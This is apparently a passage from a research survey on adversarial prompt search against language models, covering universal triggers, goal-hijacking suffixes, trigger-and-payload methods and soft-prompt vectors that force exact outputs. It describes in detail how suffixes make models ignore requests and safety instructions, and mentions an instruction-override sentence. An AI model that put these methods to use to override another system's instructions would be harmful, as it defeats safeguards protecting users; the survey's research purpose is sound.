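To find a trigger u for a target text y, a search program takes a sample of N contexts and minimises the average loss over all of them:

(1/N) · [L(x₁, u) + L(x₂, u) + … + L(x_N, u)].

Here L(x, u) is the GCG loss for y after the context x and the trigger u. The search can be GCG, modified to score each candidate swap on every context in the sample. Researchers then add the finished trigger to new contexts and count how often the model outputs y. This gives a success rate for contexts of that kind but doesn't prove that the trigger works in all of them. Even if the trigger never fails in 1,000 test contexts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

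As with a loss summed over positions, the trigger with the lowest average loss may not have the highest success rate. Suppose the target is the token "kettle" and the sample has three contexts. One trigger gives "kettle" a probability of 90% in two contexts and 5% in the third, so its average loss is 1.07. Another gives it 40% in all three, so its average loss is 0.92. The search selects the second trigger. But if some other token has a probability of 45% in each context under that trigger, it never forces "kettle", while the first trigger forces it in two contexts.

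A shared trigger for "The kettle boiled over at noon." has to elicit the whole sentence, as a whole-text prompt does, and keep eliciting it when the context changes. A whole-text prompt has only one context, so it can rely on the particular words there. A trigger that forces the same single-token label on any document works across contexts but elicits only one token, so it is no evidence that a fixed prompt can elicit a long text.

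Adding contexts does not change the counting limit, which applies to each context separately. The trigger does not have to contain information about the context, because the output is the same for every context.

### Fitted and shared prompts on the same model

A prompt fitted to one context should do better there than a shared one, because the search has fewer conditions to satisfy. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*. On average, the shared prompts' success rate was lower than the fitted ones' by about 11 percentage points with GCG and about 8 points with an improved version of GCG.

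These gaps are only a rough guide. A judging program decided whether each answer complied with a request that the model should refuse, so success did not require an exact string. With the fitted prompts, the model produced the exact target string more often than the judge recorded a success. Li and colleagues also tested each fitted prompt on the request it was made for, but they trained the shared prompts on ten requests and tested them on 510 others. Results for shared prompts varied so much over ten runs that, for both search methods, the best run beat the average for fitted prompts.

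Moving fitted prompts to new contexts has a much clearer effect. In *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted each of 50 strings to one ordinary request, then tried every string on 1,000 other requests. On average, the model gave the exact target response only 0.6% of the time. The strings evidently depended on the wording of the requests they were made for.

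### One fixed response to any request

In goal hijacking, a string added to a user's request makes the model ignore the request and give a response chosen in advance. Huang and colleagues looked for suffixes that would do this for any ordinary request. They chose ten target responses, each representing a different type of harmful content, and searched for a separate 128-token suffix for each response and model. The search used 50 requests from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, and the models had standing instructions to give safe answers. The researchers tested the suffixes on 1,000 requests and counted only responses that matched the target exactly.

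| Model | Average success over ten responses | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 93.4% | 82.9–98.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 85.1% | 73.4–92.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 81.3% | 69.5–91.9% |
| Guanaco 7B | 80.9% | 71.7–94.5% |

This is strong evidence that one fixed string can force a full sentence in many contexts. It does not show that a short prompt can elicit a longer text, since one of the target responses had only 20 tokens, less than a sixth of the suffix's length.

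Plain instructions did much worse. A suffix that asked the model to ignore the previous sentence and output one of the target responses succeeded 6.3% of the time. With a harmless three-word sentence as the target, the rate rose to 39.9%. Refusals probably explain part of this difference, but they can't explain most of the failures with the harmless sentence. In some of those failures, the model may have added an introduction before the sentence, which an exact-match test counts as wrong.

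The results also include another search failure. An earlier method, which uses all the training requests in every round, averaged 54.3% on Llama 2 after about a day on one high-end processor, but it scored zero on three of the ten responses. Huang and colleagues found suffixes for those three that worked on at least 82.9% of the test requests, so the zeros came from the search and its time limit.

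### How the training requests affect the result

Huang and colleagues' method starts with one request and adds another whenever the current suffix works on at least 80% of those already in use. The early rounds therefore take little computation, and each new request starts from a suffix that already works on most of the others. If we measure computation by adding up the number of requests processed in each round, fitting a suffix to a single request on Llama 2 took 462 on average, while fitting one to all requests took 5,626, or about 12 times as much.

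Most of the benefit of choosing varied requests comes from avoiding near-duplicates, which random sampling usually does. With 50 versions of one question about staying healthy, the suffix worked on only 5% of the test requests. With 50 requests chosen to have very different meanings, it worked on 92.6% for the same response. Five random sets gave between 80.0% and 90.1%, and a set chosen from the same collection to have low diversity gave 82.8%. Across all ten responses, sets chosen for variety averaged 93.4% and random sets 86.2%, and the varied sets did better on every response.

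For one response, ten training requests gave a success rate of 46.4%, twenty gave 75.0% and fifty gave 92.6%. With 60 to 80 requests the rate stayed between 85% and 91%, though the search took more computation. Huang and colleagues also found that the search finished sooner if it began with the requests closest in meaning to the target response.

When the target response grew from 20 to 50 tokens, success fell from 92.6% to 80.2% and the search took about seven times as much computation. The researchers also tried halving the suffix to 64 tokens, but the search had not finished after three days. These are single comparisons, so they don't show how the required suffix length grows with target length. But they fit Geiping and colleagues' earlier finding that longer targets need longer prompts or more effort.

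### Trigger and payload

A suffix of this kind works for one response, so each new response needs a new search. In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) avoid repeating the search by dividing the added text into a payload and a trigger. The payload is the text that the model should output, written out in full. The trigger is a fixed string that makes the model output the payload, with one piece placed before the payload and one after it. Wallace and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2019 with a question-answering model, which returned whatever phrase they placed between certain tokens.

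Liang and colleagues varied the context and the target when they trained the trigger. They took ordinary instructions and put the trigger and payload at a random point in the user's text. The target was a wrong answer to the instruction, an irrelevant answer in the right format, or the answer to a different instruction. They converted half of the targets to JSON, a structured format that programs can read. They trained on 5,000 examples and tested on 800 others.

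The search was a modified form of GCG that gave extra weight to the least probable token of each target. This suits exact copying, because one wrong token prevents a match even if all the others are nearly certain. In the first rounds, the search scored only the beginning of each target, since a model that has begun to copy a passage usually continues.

Liang and colleagues compared their triggers with a handwritten sentence telling the model to ignore other instructions and output the text that follows. They counted exact outputs, outputs that began with the exact target and then continued, and outputs whose beginning was nearly identical to the target. Each column in the table includes the successes from the column before it.

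| Model and trigger | Exact output | Exact beginning | Nearly exact beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B, handwritten | 11.8% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2 7B, optimised | 67.8% | 71.6% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, handwritten | 11.9% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, optimised | 54.1% | 63.0% | 70.6% |

The handwritten sentence is a weak comparison because the researchers tried only one wording. It almost never worked for plain text, and nearly all its successes were with JSON. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, a different chat model with no competing instruction copied about 70% of passages exactly. A better request might therefore close part of the gap with the optimised triggers, but those triggers had to overcome an unrelated task the model was already supposed to do.

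The failures suggest that the model was copying. In one example, it produced the payload, then repeated the second piece of the trigger and the user's text that followed. In another, it reproduced a passage but corrected the capitalization. Most similarity scores were close to 0 or 1, as we would expect if the model either starts copying or continues with its original task.

This trigger works for every target only because the payload supplies the text, so the counting limit still holds. If the trigger has m tokens and the target has n, the complete prompt has at least n + m tokens, so it is always longer than the target.

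### Why shared triggers might work

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a geometric explanation. A language model represents text as vectors, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. The paper suggests that a trigger's vector lies in the same region as that of the text it was trained to elicit. The model would then process a trigger that looks like nonsense to a person as a meaningful passage on the target's subject, and continue it.

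They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model, with a trigger from the 2019 experiments that elicits abusive text. For each sentence in ten groups, they averaged the vectors from the model's last layer into one vector of 768 numbers. They then used UMAP, which reduces vectors to fewer numbers while keeping nearby vectors close together where possible. The trigger lay close to its target text and to similar text it had not been trained on, and farther from unrelated sentences. This held for settings from 3 to 250 dimensions. Two more triggers, about the flat-earth theory and opposition to vaccination, gave similar results.

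This explanation has a weakness. The two triggers also lay close to sentences that opposed the target view, and the model sometimes wrote such sentences when given the triggers. Closeness therefore seems to reflect the topic more than the trigger's effect. Both triggers contain words about their topic, so other words on the same topic might lie just as close to the target text without forcing any output.

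Word order also matters. When Subhash and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the first trigger's four words, only six produced coherent text of the intended kind, and five of those had the same last word. Checking whether the failed orders lie farther from the target text would test the explanation more directly. The researchers warn that reducing the number of dimensions may give an incomplete picture.

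The geometric explanation may help explain triggers for a topic, but exact text is harder, because many sentences on one subject lie close together and an exact match requires a particular one. It also doesn't easily explain the trigger that Liang and colleagues found, which works for thousands of unrelated targets and can't be close in meaning to all of them. A general tendency to copy whatever lies between the two pieces fits that case better.

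Later work proposes other mechanisms. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that suffixes that work on more requests also dominate the model's attention more strongly. *FlipJev* (October 2026) studies Jev, a model that makes decisions about documents, and suffixes that change its answers on documents not used in the search for those suffixes. It examines whether a model obeys a trigger as an instruction or reacts to particular words in it.

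The evidence in *FlipJev* suggests that the suffixes work through particular words rather than as instructions. They changed Jev's answer on 122 of 264 new documents. If Jev was obeying them as commands, adding a "boundary instruction" to the input should have weakened them, but the number rose to 155. Suffixes made for one type of answer changed 37% of answers of that type and only 3% of the other type, even though Jev gave both in the same response. A choice between a few decisions is much easier to influence than a long text, so a trigger that forces an exact sentence may work differently.

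### Transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that some triggers found on open models also worked on other models, including commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reproduced part of that result but found no consistent transfer across 13 open models. Triggers did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat in either direction. As in other work on refusals, Meade and colleagues measured whether the answer was harmful rather than whether it matched an exact string.

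Triggers transferred especially poorly to models trained on preferences between answers, such as Llama 2 Chat and Gemma. Models trained only on example answers were easier to affect. On several of these, triggers also worked on requests that the search had not used, including requests on other subjects. A trigger can therefore work across many contexts without working across models. However, all the requests were of similar length, and Meade and colleagues note that the triggers might do worse with longer ones.

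Some triggers may have failed to transfer because the search hadn't found triggers that worked in the first place. Two of the three triggers trained jointly on the two Llama 2 chat models had no effect on either model, so they are a poor test of transfer. Meade and colleagues used only GCG with 20-token triggers, and they do not claim that transferable triggers don't exist. Huang and colleagues used 128-token suffixes and had a different goal, and Llama 2 7B Chat had the highest success rate of their four models. Preference training therefore doesn't make a model hard to force in general.

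Liang and colleagues tested whether a trigger found on one model still produces the exact output on another, but only between related models. They reused the Qwen-2 7B trigger on other Qwen models and the Llama-3.1 8B trigger on other Llama models.

| Tested on | Handwritten, exact output | Optimised, exact output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 13.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen-2 57B | 7.3% | 16.8% |
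| Qwen-2 72B | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 6.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 11.0% | 13.3% |

The optimised triggers beat the handwritten sentence on every model, by about 2 to 36 percentage points. Neither model size nor version predicts the result well. The Qwen trigger transferred better to newer models of similar size than to larger models of its own version, while the Llama trigger did better on Llama-3 70B than on Llama-3 8B. On Llama-3.1 70B, the output began with the exact target 56.7% of the time, so in many of the failures there the model produced the target but kept generating text after it.

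No one has yet fully explained when a trigger will transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) says the field lacked a rigorous analysis of the question. It identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer between prompts and models. These correlations can help to predict which triggers will transfer, but they do not establish why.

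### Where the string stands

Many searches put the trigger after the request and test it only there. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that success depends on whether the trigger comes before or after the request, and that neither position is best for every model. They also report higher success rates when they try both positions, but they count a success in either one, so the combined rate can never be lower than the rate for a single position.

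Their results complicate the attention-based explanation. When a successful string came before the request, the request received more attention than the string in most layers of the model. Strong attention to the trigger may therefore be a feature of successful suffixes, not a requirement for every successful trigger.

Position had much less effect in Liang and colleagues' experiments. On Qwen-2, triggers closer to the end of the user's text worked somewhat more often, but the correlation was about 0.12, so position explained little more than 1% of the variation in exact success. This is likely because Liang and colleagues trained their triggers at random positions, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues fitted each string to a single position. Position is part of the context, so a trigger trained at only one position may depend on it, just as a trigger trained on only one request depends on that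 request's wording.

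## 2025 onward: one learned vector that reproduces a whole text

Searches over tokens tend to produce prompts that are longer than the text they force. In 2025, researchers searched over vectors instead and found that one learned vector, which takes up a single position in the input, could make a model reproduce a passage of more than 1,500 tokens with almost no errors under teacher forcing. Such a vector is a soft prompt, so nobody can type it into a chatbot, but the experiments show that one prompt of this kind can elicit nearly all of a long text.

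### Training one vector for one text

Kuratov and colleagues freeze the model's weights, put a randomly initialized vector m in front of a text y₁…yₙ, and train the vector. They use GCG's loss, summed over the tokens of the text, with m in place of the hard prompt.

Ordinary gradient descent works well here because the vector doesn't have to be rounded to a token. Training runs for up to 5,000 steps and stops early if every token of the text ranks first. Each text needs its own vector and training run, which takes 10 to 20 minutes on a high-end processor for the larger models and longer texts. Afterwards, the model should generate the text from the vector alone.

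One of the researchers' three measures is decoding capacity, the greatest length of text at which more than 99% of the tokens rank first under teacher forcing. For book text, they tested 50 passages at each of 16 lengths between 64 and 3,072 tokens, so a capacity of 1,568 means that the next length tested, 2,048, did not meet the threshold.

Token gain is the number of tokens that rank first with the vector minus the number that rank first without it. Information gain is the drop in the text's total surprise, in bits:

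information gain = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | m y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a model without the vector ranks the correct token as most likely at three of the seven positions in "The kettle boiled over at noon.", and its surprisal for the whole sentence is 21 bits. With the vector, the model ranks all seven tokens first and the surprisal falls to 1 bit, so sampling would produce the whole sentence half the time. The token gain is 4 and the information gain is 20 bits. Both gains exclude what the model could predict from the earlier words alone.

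### How much text one vector holds

Kuratov and colleagues tested mainly on passages from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. They also tried recent fan fiction and strings of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000.

| Model | Capacity, books | Capacity, fan fiction | Capacity, random words | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
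| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 80 | 65 | 396 bits | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Size alone does not explain the differences. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors with 2,048 entries, but the Llama model reproduces about three times as much book text. Pythia-2.8B, larger than either, reproduced only 128 tokens. Architecture matters less than one might expect, since Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention layers, also reached 512 tokens.

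Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, and the vectors and tokens together filled its context window of 2,048 positions. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors could hold all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, on the 8B model. They extrapolated from much shorter texts, however, and the 1B model's capacity gains were already less than proportional at 16 vectors.

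### Why the limit depends on predictability

Whether a vector can hold a text depends more on the text's total surprise under the model, measured in bits, than on its length. On Llama-3.1-8B, switching from books to random words halves the number of tokens a vector can hold but lowers the information gain, the number of bits of surprise the vector removes, by only 7%. Kuratov and colleagues plotted each passage's total surprise before and after training the vector. The model reproduced passages correctly if their surprise was below a threshold, which varied by model. Above the threshold, the vector removed about the same number of bits from every passage, regardless of length. On the 8B model, a passage that carries 6,000 bits would therefore still have about 1,100 bits left. A vector can hold about twice as many tokens of a text that has half as many bits per token.

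Tarasov and colleagues found the same pattern for single tokens. They lengthened the target one token at a time and counted the training steps that each new token needed. Tokens that were more surprising to the model without the vector tended to take more steps, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 on four models. The correlation was positive in every passage they tested but far from perfect, so other things must also make a token hard to add.

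The Pythia models don't fit the rule well, because their information gain is 26% to 46% higher for random words than for books. One possible reason is that a vector can save bits without storing any particular word. If it only shifts the model's predictions away from normal prose, every random word becomes a little more likely.

Kuratov and colleagues used fan fiction to test whether the models had simply memorised the passages, since PG-19 is part of Pythia's training data and probably of Llama's. They collected 21 long stories published after October 2024, when the models they tested already existed. Capacity was the same as for books on most models and slightly higher on Pythia-1.4B, so memory of the books gave no visible advantage. The random words are stronger evidence against memorisation, because no model could have seen those sequences. A compression ratio like that of Schwarzschild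 and colleagues would therefore not measure memorisation if it allowed soft prompts, because one vector can reproduce 1,568 tokens of a story the model has never seen.

An imposed context between the vector and the output made little difference in one test. Tarasov and colleagues put the vector first, then 128 to 1,024 tokens of a book, and trained the vector to reproduce only what came next. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, the vector reproduced between 353 and 364 tokens on average, compared with 335 without context. This is encouraging for controlling output from a distance, but the context led naturally into the target. In the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues, the passages often favoured a different next token, and a vector might reproduce fewer tokens if it had to overcome such a passage.

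### The capacity bound and how much of it models use

A vector's size limits how many arbitrary tokens it can encode. With 16-bit entries, the limit is 1,931 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, and about 3,862 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096.

Kuratov and colleagues estimate how much of the vector's capacity a model uses by dividing the token gain by this ceiling. The gain is 426 tokens on the 1B model and 1,094 on the 8B model, which gives 22% and 28%. These shares are too high, because the ceiling is calculated for arbitrary tokens, while the gain is measured on ordinary prose, whose tokens need far fewer bits. Measured in bits, the 8B model uses 4,866 of 65,536, or about 7%.

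They also assign the 3B and 8B models the same vector length, 4,096 entries, and conclude that the larger model uses its vector much better. But *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) lists 3,072 entries for the 3B model, which raises that model's share from 19% to 25%, close to the 8B model's 28%.

Some of the unused bits reflect the search rather than a limit of the model, because better searches find vectors that hold more. Tarasov and colleagues wrote the vector as Wz + b, where z has 32 to 256 entries, and trained W, z and b together. The result is still one vector of the usual length, so the ordinary search could have found it. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the average length reproduced with every token ranked first rose from 335 to 957 tokens. On Gemma 3 4B it rose from 214 to 697, and on Llama-3.1-8B from 1,438 to 1,697. The published capacities are therefore lower bounds, like the success rates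 of searches over tokens.

Placing a learned vector in every layer, as in prefix-tuning, raises the capacity much further. Tarasov and colleagues reproduced texts of 8,192 tokens this way on the 3B and 8B Llama models, and ran out of memory before they found a limit. The 8B model has 32 layers, so this is 256 tokens per vector. A user who controls only the input cannot set these vectors.

### From 99% to an exact text

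The capacities above do not show that the model can generate these texts unaided. Tarasov and colleagues found that the few errors the 99% criterion allows usually fall on the first two tokens and spoil everything after them. This is partly because the loss gives every token the same weight, so two badly predicted tokens at the start of a long passage raise the average very little.

With three times the weight on those two tokens, Llama-3.2-1B produced the first one correctly in every passage but still got the second wrong in every passage, and greedy decoding matched less than 1% of the text.

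Adding one token at a time works better. Tarasov and colleagues first train the vector on the first token alone. When that token ranks first, they add the second and continue training the same vector. They stop when a new token takes too many steps. Every token of the final text then ranks first under teacher forcing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average length was 1,438 tokens, so requiring perfect accuracy reduces capacity only slightly.

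Even then, ordinary greedy decoding reproduced only 68.5% of the text on average. By the induction argument it should have been 100%, but training stops as soon as the right token is barely ahead, so rounding differences can again put the wrong token first. More precise arithmetic did not help, but keeping the input at the fixed length used in training recovered most of the lost tokens. The perfect greedy scores in the paper's main results therefore depend on how the decoding is run.

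The alternative is to keep training until the right token leads by a clear margin. The margin applies to the model's raw scores, where a lead of 1 makes the right token e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as its nearest rival. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows:

| Required lead | Extra weight on tokens with too small a lead | Average length | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 1,346 tokens | 91.0% |
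| 2.0 | no | 1,251 | 97.1% |
| 0.5 | yes | 786 | 90.7% |
| 1.0 | yes | 700 | 100% |

Combining the extra weight from the third and fourth rows with the Wz + b method, and requiring a lead of 1, gave an average of 843 tokens at 100%. Ordinary decoding produced every token of all 50 passages, so this result is better evidence that one fixed vector can elicit a whole text than the 1,568 figure is. For texts of this kind, perfect reliability seems to reduce capacity by about half, though a better search might shrink that loss.

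### Exact reproduction in English and Spanish

Sastre and Rosá add a new "memory token" to the vocabulary and train only its vector on one text, stopping when the model produces the text exactly or after 3,000 steps. The target includes the end-of-text symbol, so a successful vector also makes the model stop in the right place.

The tests used 20 short pieces of a recent English blog post, 20 long pieces of the same post, and 20 sections of a Spanish university website. The table shows how many of each were reproduced perfectly.

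| Model | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 8B model's results show the effect is not limited to English or old books. Sastre and Rosá state that greedy decoding reproduces the text once training has converged, but they measured accuracy while giving the model the correct earlier tokens. Some of the vectors they counted as successes could therefore fail during greedy decoding because of rounding, as did many that Tarasov and colleagues trained without a margin.

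The failures on the smaller models probably come from the search rather than from a lack of suitable vectors. The 1B model reproduced only one of the 20 long English texts, though Tarasov and colleagues got an average of 402 tokens from the same model, with every token ranked first. On those long texts, the 1B model used an average of 2,988 of the 3,000 steps allowed, so almost every run ended at the limit. The 8B model needed an average of 708. Model size clearly affects how easy a vector is to find, but these counts are much weaker evidence about which vectors exist.

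### Two vectors and a single pass

In all of these experiments, the model also has the preceding words to work with, either from the text itself or from its own output. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed them. To produce a text of n tokens, they give the model one vector e followed by n − 1 copies of a second vector m:

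e, m, m, …, m.

The model's output at the first position has to be y₁, its output at the second position y₂, and so on. One pass through the network produces the whole text, and the input contains none of it.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of book text or fan fiction and up to 512 tokens of random words, with at least 99% accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B reached 362 and 256 tokens, respectively. A wrong token doesn't affect later ones, as it could in free-running generation, because no output is fed back into the input. An accuracy of 99% therefore means that 99% of the text is correct.

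With only one vector, repeated n times, accuracy was 45% on texts of two tokens and 1% on texts of 256. Mezentsev and Oseledets suspect that the model needs a separate first vector as an "attention sink", a position that absorbs attention when there is nothing useful to attend to. But one repeated vector cannot work in any case, because it makes the model's top-ranked token the same at every position. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions. If all the inputs are the same, so are the value vectors, and their average is the same at every position, whatever the weights. Llama models use position only to set those weights, so the inputs to every later layer are also identical across positions, as is the final output.

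When the first vector, e, differs from the later ones, the first layer's output can vary across later positions, because it mixes the value vectors of e and m in proportions that can change with position. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) found that attention to e on Llama-3.2-1B was usually strongest at early positions and faded later, though the pattern varied between layers. The model could use a gradual change like this to track its position in the text.

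Either vector can be shared between texts. Mezentsev and Oseledets took 256 passages of 256 tokens and used one m for all of them, with a separate e for each passage. The best of ten random starts gave an average accuracy of about 100%, while the average over all ten was 83%. Sharing e instead worked about as well. This resembles the trigger and payload that Liang and colleagues used with hard prompts, where one part stays fixed and the other determines the text.

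When the model generated natural text in a single pass, without seeing the preceding words, two vectors usually encoded about half as much information as in ordinary generation, and sometimes only a fifth. For random words there was little difference, presumably because earlier random words don't help to predict later ones. The single pass also produced text 279 times as fast on average, not counting the thousands of training steps needed to find the vectors.

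### Many vectors for the same text

Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same text from different random starts were hardly more alike than vectors for different texts. In every case they examined, the straight line between two vectors that reproduced the text passed through points that produced errors.

Tarasov and colleagues started from the same vector each time and varied only the step size. The good vectors they reached were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point and lay in almost unrelated directions.

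This is unsurprising because a vector on the 8B model has about 2⁶⁵˒⁵³⁶ possible values, while there are only roughly 2⁴˒⁸⁶⁶ typical texts that carry 4,866 bits. Dividing the vectors among those texts would give each text an average of about 2⁶⁰˒⁶⁷⁰ vectors.

For the two-vector method, Mezentsev and Oseledets connected good solutions for the same text with slightly curved paths, at most 1.2 times as long as the straight line between them. The model still reproduced the text from points along these paths. They hope this will make it possible to train a separate network that computes the vectors directly from a text, without a new search for each text. Nobody has shown such paths for the single-vector method of Kuratov and colleagues.

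The region of vectors that work shrinks as the text gets longer. Tarasov and colleagues took a flat slice through the space around the training path and measured the share of it where accuracy stayed above 90%. That share shrank to about a hundredth between the first tokens and the longest text a vector could hold. Bondarenko and colleagues added random noise to e in the two-vector method, and accuracy fell as the noise grew with all four kinds of noise they tried. But they had stopped training at 90% accuracy, so their experiment does not show how much noise they could add and still reproduce a text exactly.

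### What the vector does inside the model

In some middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the learned vector receives 20% to 60% of all attention. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether it works by drawing attention away from everything else. They blocked attention to the vector in chosen layers. Blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced the accuracy of the reproduced text. Blocking it in the late layers, one at a time, changed almost nothing, even though attention to the vector was highest there. The same happened on Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. High attention to a prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the prompt works, which is also a reason to be cautious about the attention-based explanation of universal triggers.

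The model extracts the text from the vector gradually, over many layers. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained the shortened model. A vector held an average of 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 in the full 36-layer model.

Knowledge of language seems to contribute less than one would expect from these numbers. When the researchers replaced all the layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones but kept its input and output vectors, a learned vector still reproduced 148 tokens, compared with 335 for the intact model. Replacing only the output vectors with random ones cut the figure to 33. A learned vector can evidently make a network with random layers produce a text of moderate length, as long as the network keeps its trained output vectors.

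It is less clear whether the vector stores the meaning of the text. Bondarenko and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the vectors for original texts and their paraphrases, and saw that m grouped texts by meaning more clearly than e did. This is suggestive, but they judged the grouping by eye. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that the vectors for two continuations of the same passage were closer together than those of equally similar texts from different passages, so the vectors must reflect something about what could have come before the text.

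The model cannot easily use this information for anything else. Sastre and Rosá could not get it to do other tasks with the stored text without further training. Tarasov and colleagues put a learned vector in front of the passage it encoded and had Llama-3.1-8B choose the best of four endings. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%, even though the whole passage was still in the prompt. On a different test, a random vector in the same position lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Blocking attention to the learned vector in the first several layers restored normal accuracy, but the vector could then no longer reproduce the passage. The vector therefore behaves more like a control signal for one output than a summary the model can use.

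### How long an equivalent hard prompt would be

One vector's information gain on the 8B model, 4,866 bits, allows a rough comparison with hard prompts. A hard token from Llama 3's vocabulary carries at most 16.97 bits, so a hard prompt would need at least 4,866/16.97 ≈ 287 tokens to carry as much. If a prompt of that length reproduced a passage of 1,568 tokens, its compression ratio would be about 5.5.

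The shortest hard prompt for a typical passage is probably longer than 290 tokens. That length would be enough only if nearly every prompt led to a different plausible passage, as with the earlier estimate for 100-token passages, but many prompts lead to the same output or to nonsense. The estimate also does not show that a prompt of that length exists for a given passage, or that anyone could find it.

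The learned vector also gives little help in finding a prompt made of ordinary tokens. Rounding it to the nearest token loses almost all of the 4,866 bits, because there are only 128,256 tokens to choose from. A token search would have to start again with a 287-token prompt, which can be changed into almost 37 million others by swapping a single token. A GCG run with the settings of Zou and colleagues tests 256,000 prompts, less than 1% of that number, and each swap would change the probabilities of all 1,568 target tokens at once.

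If the model can accurately copy a 1,568-token passage, a prompt containing the passage and a request to repeat it will reproduce the text, so the shortest hard prompt needs at most a few more than 1,568 tokens. For a typical passage of this length, the shortest hard prompt is therefore probably between 290 and 1,600 tokens long. The experiments with learned vectors don't narrow this range, because none of them searched over tokens.

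## 2025 onward: whether every output has some input

Experiments with learned vectors can show only that particular texts have a soft prompt. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that for trained networks built like GPT models, every possible output has some input that produces it. However, the inputs and outputs in their theorem are both sequences of vectors, and the input is as long as the output.

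### Surjective functions and "almost always"

A function is surjective if every element of its output space has at least one input that produces it. On the real numbers, x³ is surjective because every number has a cube root, but x² is not because no real number has a negative square.

Many networks give a constant output when all their weights are zero, so we can't expect a type of network to be surjective for every choice of weights. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore ask whether a type is "almost always" surjective, meaning that the weights for which it isn't surjective form a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution fall in it with probability zero. The definition also lets a network miss a measure-zero set of outputs.

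| Building block | Almost always surjective, according to Jiang and Haghtalab |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network with ReLU or GeLU | no |
| Two-layer network with LeakyReLU | yes |
| Softmax attention | no |
| Linear attention | yes |
| Two-layer network or attention, with pre-layer normalisation | yes |

A two-layer network multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function can be one such as ReLU, which turns negative entries into zero, GeLU, which is a smooth version of ReLU, or LeakyReLU, which only shrinks negative entries. Linear attention doesn't require the weights to be positive and add up to one, as ordinary (softmax) attention does.

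A "no" in the table is a weak result. For ReLU, Jiang and Haghtalab consider weights for which one row of the second matrix is entirely positive, so the corresponding output entry can't fall below a fixed number. The set of such weights has positive volume, but if signs were random, a row of 3,072 entries (the width in the smallest GPT-2) would be all positive with probability 2⁻³⁰⁷². The proof therefore doesn't show that a typical network of this type misses any outputs. For a two-layer ReLU network with a single output, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an exponential-time test for surjectivity.

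With softmax attention, an output at the second position or later may have no input that produces it. For some weights, a position attends less to itself the longer its own vector is. A very long vector then contributes almost nothing to the average, so no input can produce a very long output.

The "yes" for LeakyReLU is too broad. Let L(x) be x for positive numbers and 0.1x for negative ones. The network L(x) + L(−x) equals 0.9 times the absolute value of x, so its output is never negative. Slightly different weights also leave some outputs unreachable, so the set of failing weights has positive volume. An appendix to *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* proves the result under a narrower condition, which almost all weights satisfy if the middle layer is as wide as the input. GPT-style models don't depend on this case, because they use pre-layer normalisation.

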